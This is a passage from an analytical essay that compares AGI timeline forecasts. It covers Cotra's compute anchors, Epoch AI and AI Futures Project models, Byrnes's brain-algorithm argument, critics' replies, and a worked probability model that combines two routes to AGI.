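| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
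| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

The anchors did matter, but they matter less the faster effective compute grows. Switching from the short horizon to the long one adds 13 years to the forecast at 3.6-fold growth, but only seven at 10.7-fold growth. The faster growth rate also brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten years.

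Alexander thinks METR's results already rule out the shortest horizon, because models can now do tasks that take people hours. But he confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length. If anything, METR's results support the short-horizon anchor.

Cotra used the brain to set the size of her hypothetical model, but not the horizon length, which accounts for most of the differences among the network anchors. Her model has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which had 175 billion. If she had believed that a model of GPT-3's size would be enough, with the same amount of computation per parameter, her formula would have required about 660,000 times less computation. At 3.6-fold annual growth, the forecast date would have been about ten years earlier.

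Comparing AI with the brain therefore gave Cotra a reason to expect that AGI was still far beyond the models of 2020, which was useful when someone might have thought GPT-3 was nearly enough. We still don't know whether the comparison correctly estimated how far. Alexander thinks the anchors fit both AI's progress since 2020 and the distance that still seems to remain, but he calls the latter a subjective impression.

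### Training runs measured in lifetimes

Existing models come closer to testing the lifetime anchor than any other. One of the largest published estimates for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, that is 500 lifetimes, compared with two and a half for PaLM.

With Cotra's inefficiency factor of 1,000, the requirement rises to 10^27 FLOP, twice what Grok 4 used. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a run of that size would come about six months after Grok 4. Some company has probably passed 10^27 FLOP by now, but leading developers rarely publish the figures needed to confirm it.

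That comparison doesn't account for better algorithms. Cotra stated her requirements for the methods of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the next five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28. If they improved by 30% a year, as she assumed, it was equivalent to about 2 × 10^27, below the median. Whether training has reached the anchor's median therefore depends on how fast algorithms improved, and her estimate of that rate caused much of the error in her dates.

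If the higher figure is right, more than half of the lifetime anchor's probability was on amounts of computation that companies have already used without transforming the economy. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, so ruling those amounts out removes about 3% of the probability in her whole forecast.

The network anchors will be a more important test. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from the higher figure for Grok 4, it would reach the short-horizon median in 2027 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030. By then it would have passed the medians of anchors that Cotra gave 65% of the weight. If training runs of that size produced nothing transformative, Karnofsky's assumption that brute force can work would look much less likely.

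Growth may slow before then. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Companies can increase their use of compute faster than the supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would go from a quarter of the total to all of it in about three years. Slower growth in compute could also slow the improvement in algorithms because, according to Epoch AI, the innovations that helped DeepSeek the most work best at large scale.

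### What forecasters use instead

Some forecasters have kept the structure of Cotra's forecast but replaced its brain-based estimate of the computation required. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws instead, which are measured relations between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. As a model's predictions improve, a judge needs to read more of its writing to tell it from a person's. Epoch AI estimates how much computation would make the two indistinguishable over the length of a demanding task, such as writing a scientific paper, and treats the result as a bound on the computation transformative AI requires. It then combines that bound with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra did. The scaling laws come from real models, but the forecaster has to extend them well beyond the data.

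The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from METR's time horizon. It estimates how long the horizon would have to be for AI to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, and how much effective compute it would take to reach that length. Its model then calculates how automated programming would speed up further research.

The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and then improves very rapidly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose surprisingly slowly. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid improvement would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. Daniel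 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of programming is 2029, and Eli Lifland's is the early 2030s.

A forecast that didn't rely on the brain predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, while Cotra's growth rates were too low. A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon doesn't need to know how much a brain computes, but still has to decide what length of task is enough. Nobody has measured whether a model that can complete a month-long programming task could also replace the person who decides which software to write.

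## Can a theory of how the brain works tell us when AGI will arrive?

Cotra tried to estimate how much computation AGI needs without knowing how the brain learns. Steven Byrnes instead starts from a theory about the brain's learning algorithm and asks what would happen once somebody understood the algorithm. His forecast is the most detailed of this kind.

### From an algorithm to a price

In 2021 Byrnes assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike deep neural networks, and that researchers will eventually understand it. He compared this outlook to that of Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who has spent decades on a theory of the cortex. Byrnes concluded that once researchers understood the algorithm, they could plausibly be less than ten years from widely used, industrial-scale systems for training transformative AI, and that the training could plausibly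 cost less than $10 million. By "plausibly" he meant a probability above about 25%.

The price is roughly what the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP cost in 2020, assuming an inefficiency factor of 1 or less. The ten-year estimate is based on the history of deep learning. Seven years passed between AlexNet, the network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, and the billion-parameter GPT-2 in 2019. Engineers spent part of that time building software libraries and specialized chips. Byrnes expected much of this software and hardware to work for a new algorithm too, so he allowed three to six years for engineering, plus less than five for the training runs.

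The ten years begin when somebody understands the algorithm, and Byrnes didn't estimate when that would be. A reader asked why anyone should accept the assumptions, and Byrnes replied that he was arguing only for what follows from them. When the same reader pointed out that another route might reach AGI first, Byrnes answered that the time along any one route is an upper bound on the time until AGI. That is true, but the reliability of the bound depends on the guess about when somebody will understand the algorithm.

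### The stronger claims of 2025

By 2025 Byrnes was presenting a similar picture as his own view. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of characteristic cells. He believes they all run more or less the same fairly simple learning algorithm, starting from random connections. He guesses that once someone finds this algorithm, a model could learn from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card.

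He also expects it to take very little research to get from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years of work, over at most about two calendar years. He says *AI 2027* assumes the same step takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes argues for some of these claims and only states others.

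| Claim | Support he gave in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm | The genome is small, little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and one brain design invented everything from farming to rockets |
| Language models will never become superintelligent | He calls this his belief and declines to argue for it there |
| Training takes about one consumer graphics card | He declines to defend this there and refers readers to an earlier estimate |
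| Little research separates first usefulness from superintelligence | He argues for this at length |
| The new kind of AI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years | He offers a few comparisons and says nobody knows |

Byrnes's argument about research time relies on the difference between imitation and learning from scratch. A language model acquires human knowledge quickly by imitating text, and he expects its progress to slow where that knowledge runs out. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate. Getting such a system to play as well as a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it to play much better took little more. He likewise expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive for a long time and then pass people quickly.

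A critic replied that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. The critic pointed out that this comparison suggests language models would first automate a large share of human work, and then a well-funded company would overtake them with enormous computing power. Byrnes instead expects a small team with a few chips to overtake them.

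### Could AGI fit on one graphics card?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on its efficiency, an AGI could run at human speed on a gaming computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090 card. By AGI he meant a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate is for running the system, and he discussed training only briefly.

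Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses but lowers the top of the range to 10^14 a second. He then allows one FLOP for each spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to a hundred. The result is 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the card's 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes also thinks a program written around the brain's algorithm would need perhaps a hundred times less computation than a simulation of its neurons, though he says he gives no justification for that number.

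One of his examples shows why the saving in computing power could be large. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly required a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, but less faithful imitations played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz computers. However, people knew which details the games depended on, and nobody has a comparable list for the brain.

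Memory size and speed also matter. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, far less than one bit for each of its 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. But a reader of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers. Few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, so the card would spend much of its time fetching scattered values. To fetch one byte for each of 10^14 spikes a second, it would have to read its memory about a hundred times faster than it can. Byrnes's unexplained hundredfold saving would just about make up the difference.

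Byrnes guessed in 2025 that training the new algorithm would need a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10^22, a fiftieth of the lifetime anchor. One RTX 4090, at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would need more than seven years for this. Ten data-center chips at 10^15 FLOP/s each would need about three weeks, close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects. Ten such chips would still be cheap and easy to find, so needing them instead of one card matters little for his forecast.

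When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was that a human-level system would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, about 3,000 times his figure. Byrnes also noticed that brains seem to need about seven orders of magnitude less computation for training, relative to running, than one would expect from language models, and he had no good explanation for this.

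### Does the brain show that the algorithm is within reach?

The brain proves that some physical process can learn this well, but not that people will discover the process soon. Critics say that companies would already have found a much better algorithm if one existed, given how much money it would earn. Byrnes concedes that a single missing idea rarely delays very profitable inventions for years, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize for its proof. Mathematicians have failed to prove it since 1859, but a short proof may still exist.

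These examples answer the critics by showing that a simple idea can take a long time to find. For the same reason, believing that the algorithm is simple doesn't help anyone predict when it will be discovered.

Similarly, the genome's small size limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be, but it doesn't make the algorithm easy to find.

Byrnes warns that people often mistake their own ignorance for complexity. Someone who knew nothing about chess would find a compressed copy of a chess program's source code very complicated, even though a programmer could explain it in an afternoon. The brain may well seem more complicated than it is for the same reason. But researchers have to work out how the brain works without anyone to explain it to them, and a forecaster needs to know how long that will take.

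There is some evidence that the cortex is uniform. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to see. If one algorithm runs everywhere in the cortex, understanding it would help with vision, language and planning at once. But these experiments show only that one region can take over another's work, not how either region learns.

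Some simple learning also depends on structures outside the cortex. An animal needs its cerebellum to learn to blink at a tone that comes just before a puff of air, and much of its fear learning depends on the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. Byrnes's theory allows for this, but even a complete account of the cortex would leave out part of how an animal learns.

Readers can't check Byrnes's central premise, because nobody has the algorithm. He says neuroscientists have published dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories all disagree and the simulations based on them are toys. He suggests that someone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program that sees, talks and runs a company, a test no theory has passed. When a reader asked to discuss why 10^14 FLOP/s might be a better estimate, Byrnes said he didn't want to share anything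 publicly beyond what he had written. He hopes researchers don't find the algorithm before anyone knows how to make such an AI safe.

New candidate theories keep appearing. O'Reilly's *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) proposes three requirements for a sufficient theory. The theory must approximate a general learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, known brain circuits must be able to carry out that algorithm, and each mechanism must work in biological detail. To pass Byrnes's test, a theory that met the biological requirements would still have to produce a program that did something impressive.

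### Other theories, other dates

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, concluded that machine learning was already close to matching the brain. In *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*, he describes the brain as 10 to 15 partly independent models, each specialized for a function such as vision or memory. Treating one synapse as one parameter, he estimates that the areas most closely tied to language have 400 to 700 billion parameters, close to PaLM's 540 billion, and that the whole brain has 10 to 30 trillion. In 2022 he saw no fundamental obstacle to building something equivalent and expected AGI soon.

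The match with PaLM depends heavily on how many synapses the brain has. Millidge assumed 1,000 for each neuron in the cortex, or about 16 trillion in total. If the cortex has 100 trillion instead, the areas he counts, which make up about 6% of it, have 6 trillion, more than ten times PaLM's parameters. That difference is within the one or two orders of magnitude of error he expected. But his comparison fails for hearing. He gives the auditory cortex at least 700 billion parameters, while OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, which he lists at 1.2 billion, came close to human transcription. Either the brain is very inefficient at hearing or it does much more with sound than transcribe speech.

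Millidge and Byrnes agree that nobody knows how the brain assigns credit to its synapses. Millidge thinks this matters less, because he expects networks to learn much of what the cortex learns anyway. A reader who shares his view pointed out that several newer network designs perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that the exact design isn't the bottleneck. Another reader replied that all these designs may have the same bottleneck because they share an approach. A model by Kevin Nejad, Rui Ponte Costa and colleagues at the University of Oxford also gives Millidge some support. It suggests that the cortex's layers may suit self-supervised learning, in which a learner predicts part of its input from the rest, as language models do in pretraining.

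Another possibility is that developers have built roughly the right equivalent of the cortex but lack the parts around it. Web Directions' *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* summarizes an interview in which Adam Marblestone discussed the hypothesis that evolution gave different brain areas their own training goals at different stages of life. If the hypothesis is right, AGI might be a language model with some important additions. Developers would use these additions in existing data centers, and the largest AI companies would probably do so first.

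Other people think the brain is too intricate to copy. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial networks and "aren't wired up like that at all." Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI*, a newsletter essay, cites the brain's complexity, adaptability and social learning to argue against forecasts of superintelligence by about 2027. Cobb's point is a stronger objection to reproducing a brain than to building a machine that does the same work.

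All these people have thought carefully about the brain, but their theories imply dates for AGI that are decades apart. Forecasters without a background in neuroscience have no good way to choose among these theories, and neuroscientists may favor their own.

### Birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo argued that the brain's complexity and mystery are almost no evidence that AI will be difficult to build. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, though some questions about flapping flight remain open even today. A skeptic in the late nineteenth century could have wrongly concluded that powered flight was far off because people didn't understand how birds soared without flapping or kept their balance.

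Kokotajlo guessed that an engine's power relative to its weight mattered most. With a research assistant, he collected figures for old engines and found that people first flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He concludes that better engines determined the decade in which the airplane was invented, while skill and experiment determined who invented it. Stronger engines make a working design easier to find because even clumsy designs can fly with them, though a stronger engine wouldn't have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work.

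His other argument is about evolution. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for transformative AI, human brains would still look exactly as they do. A brain ten times larger would use too much energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would expose children to predators for longer. Natural selection would therefore favor intricate shortcuts, even if engineers with plenty of electricity could do without them.

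Kokotajlo says that someone who points to a missing feature has to show that transformative AI needs the feature and that developers won't get it soon after they have enough computation. He sketches such a case for data efficiency. An AI that learned slowly couldn't run a company, because the world would change before it had enough experience, and decades of work haven't produced machines that learn from as little data as people do. He called this a good argument but was not yet persuaded, partly because someone in 1895 could have said much the same about the energy efficiency of birds, which planes turned out not to need.

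Kokotajlo himself calls the flight example weak evidence. It is one case, and he couldn't find power or weight figures for many of the engines. Gliders, wind tunnels and methods of control improved over the same decades, so the dates alone can't show that engines were the limiting factor. Moravec picked computing speed as the key quantity for AI, and supercomputers passed his threshold without producing AGI.

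The comparison also implies that AGI should follow within a few years of training a brain-sized network for a human lifetime. PaLM reached that point in 2022 if the measure is total computation, but a network with 10^14 parameters is still far larger than any leading model whose developers have published its size. Kokotajlo deliberately left both size and training time undefined, so it's hard to say whether those few years have begun.

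### More attempts for the same money

One reader of Byrnes's 2025 argument doubted that a new algorithm would appear soon, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if the brain has one. Another reader replied that until recently almost nobody could afford to test such an idea at full scale. In 2025 a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which this reader took as a rough figure for a human lifetime of computation, cost about $200,000. The reader expected that cost to fall to about $30,000 by 2030.

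At those prices, $10 million would buy 50 such runs in 2025 and more than 300 in 2030. University groups and small companies could test ideas that only the largest laboratories could test before. This is a good reason to think discovery has become more likely each year, especially if the missing idea involves choosing settings or training signals by trial and error. It is a weaker reason if researchers don't yet know what to try. The reader who made the argument thought these considerations alone shouldn't raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

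### Earlier promises

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its largest research programs, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its aims and management, and the project moved away from simulating a whole brain. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases and shared computing tools, but no simulated human brain.

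Markram wanted to reproduce the brain's biology in detail, whereas Byrnes wants to know its algorithm and discard most of the detail. Hawkins's approach is closer to Byrnes's. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, he argued that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, an idea the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed in 1978. Hawkins founded the company Numenta in 2005 to work on it, and in 2019 he expected AGI based on the cortex within about twenty years. That deadline hasn't passed, but no system built on his theories competes with leading language models. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Numenta's Subutai Ahmad still contrasted such models with a brain that learns continuously.

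Artificial neural networks, which began as a simplified picture of neurons, did eventually succeed, after decades in which many researchers had given up on them. An essay in The Transmitter's *Machine learning* section argues that much of AI's later progress has diverged from neuroscience. These few cases suggest that an idea taken from the brain can eventually work, but that its supporters are poor at predicting when.

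### The 2026 argument over new paradigms

In 2026 two writers argued about related questions from opposite directions. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander addresses people who say that language models can't become AGI and therefore feel safe for decades. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm, meaning a basic change in how AI works, with Lindy's Law. This rule of thumb says that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. A common version gives the chance that it ends within the next x years as

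x ÷ (t + x).

By Alexander's dating, language models and the transformer design behind them are nine years old, and modern deep learning is 16. The median wait for an advance comparable to language models is therefore nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about three. For an advance comparable to deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

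The formula gives long waits the same weight as the short ones Alexander emphasizes. It also gives a 25% chance that an advance as large as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and the same chance that one as large as deep learning will take more than 48. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than this because far more people now work on AI and AI systems may soon help them.

He also expects a new paradigm to continue progress from the point where language models stop improving. Companies have little reason to risk investing in alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, companies would be confused for a few months while they tried the alternatives, then resume progress at about the old rate. He therefore advises extrapolating from language models even if they won't be the first AGI.

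Byrnes would reject that advice because he expects the new algorithm to need so little computation that existing trends can't help predict it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he looks for evidence on how fast such an algorithm would improve after its discovery. Some people think researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows. Others think each method needs many thousands of person-years of small improvements, which together save orders of magnitude of computation. The sudden jump Byrnes expects is much more likely if the first group is right.

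Epoch AI had estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Byrnes argues that this figure mostly reflects two changes whose benefits grow with model size: the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, and a 2022 correction to how developers balance a model's size against its training data. If transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, a developer who switched in 2018 and then only trained larger models would appear to gain another tenfold from better algorithms. Byrnes estimates that, apart from those two changes, improvements in the core learning algorithm have probably produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

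He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests one way to divide up the saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Byrnes chose these numbers to show that his account is possible, so they don't confirm it. They suggest that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, which he thinks brain-like AI wouldn't need in the same way. He says he has never trained a language model and that the comparison isn't strong evidence in either direction. The comparison also concerns what happens after a discovery, so even if he is right, the date of the discovery is as uncertain as before.

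### Adding a sudden discovery to a timeline

A forecaster can take Byrnes seriously without adopting his whole theory, by treating the discovery of a brain-like algorithm as a second route to AGI. Let B be the probability that developers reach AGI by a given year through language models and their successors. Let p be the probability that an algorithm of the kind Byrnes describes exists and that people could understand it. If it does, let D be the probability that someone has found it and turned it into AGI by that year. If the two routes are independent, then

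probability of AGI by that year = 1 − (1 − B) × (1 − p × D).

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10% by 2030, 25% by 2035, 40% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. For D, suppose the wait for the discovery follows Lindy's Law for an advance as large as deep learning, so t is 16 years, and that AGI arrives two years after the discovery. 2035 is nine years away, so the discovery has to come within seven years. D is then 7 ÷ (16 + 7), or 30%. With p at 30%, the combined probability of AGI by 2035 is 1 − 0.75 × 0.91, or about 32%.

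| Year | Language models alone (B) | Discovery, if the algorithm exists (D) | Combined, p = 30% | Combined, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| 2035 | 25% | 30% | 32% | 39% |
| 2040 | 40% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| 2050 | 60% | 58% | 67% | 74% |

The median moves from 2045 to about 2041 if p is 30% and to about 2038 if p is 60%. The probability for 2030 rises by only three to six percentage points. Someone who thinks AGI is likely to come from language models soon would see an even smaller change, because the second route matters only if the first hasn't already succeeded.

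The wait is as much a guess as p. If the search for the cortex's algorithm began with Mountcastle in 1978, t is 48 instead of 16, and with p at 30% the median is about 2043. Keeping t at 16 but allowing ten years after the discovery, the limit Byrnes gave in 2021, also gives a median of about 2043. The routes may also not be independent, because language models might help researchers find the algorithm or might draw people and money away from the search.

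Byrnes's own forecast is close to setting B at zero and p at one. The formula then gives a 47% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2050, the period covered by his "probably 5 to 25 years". He supports that range by noting that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was still a backwater in 2012. His impression from following the field is also that nobody is within five years of the answer. The historical comparisons don't depend on his theory of the cortex, which mainly affects p and the delay after the discovery. If a program built on a theory of the cortex learned language from about as many words as a child hears, forecasters would have direct evidence about p and could start measuring the delay.
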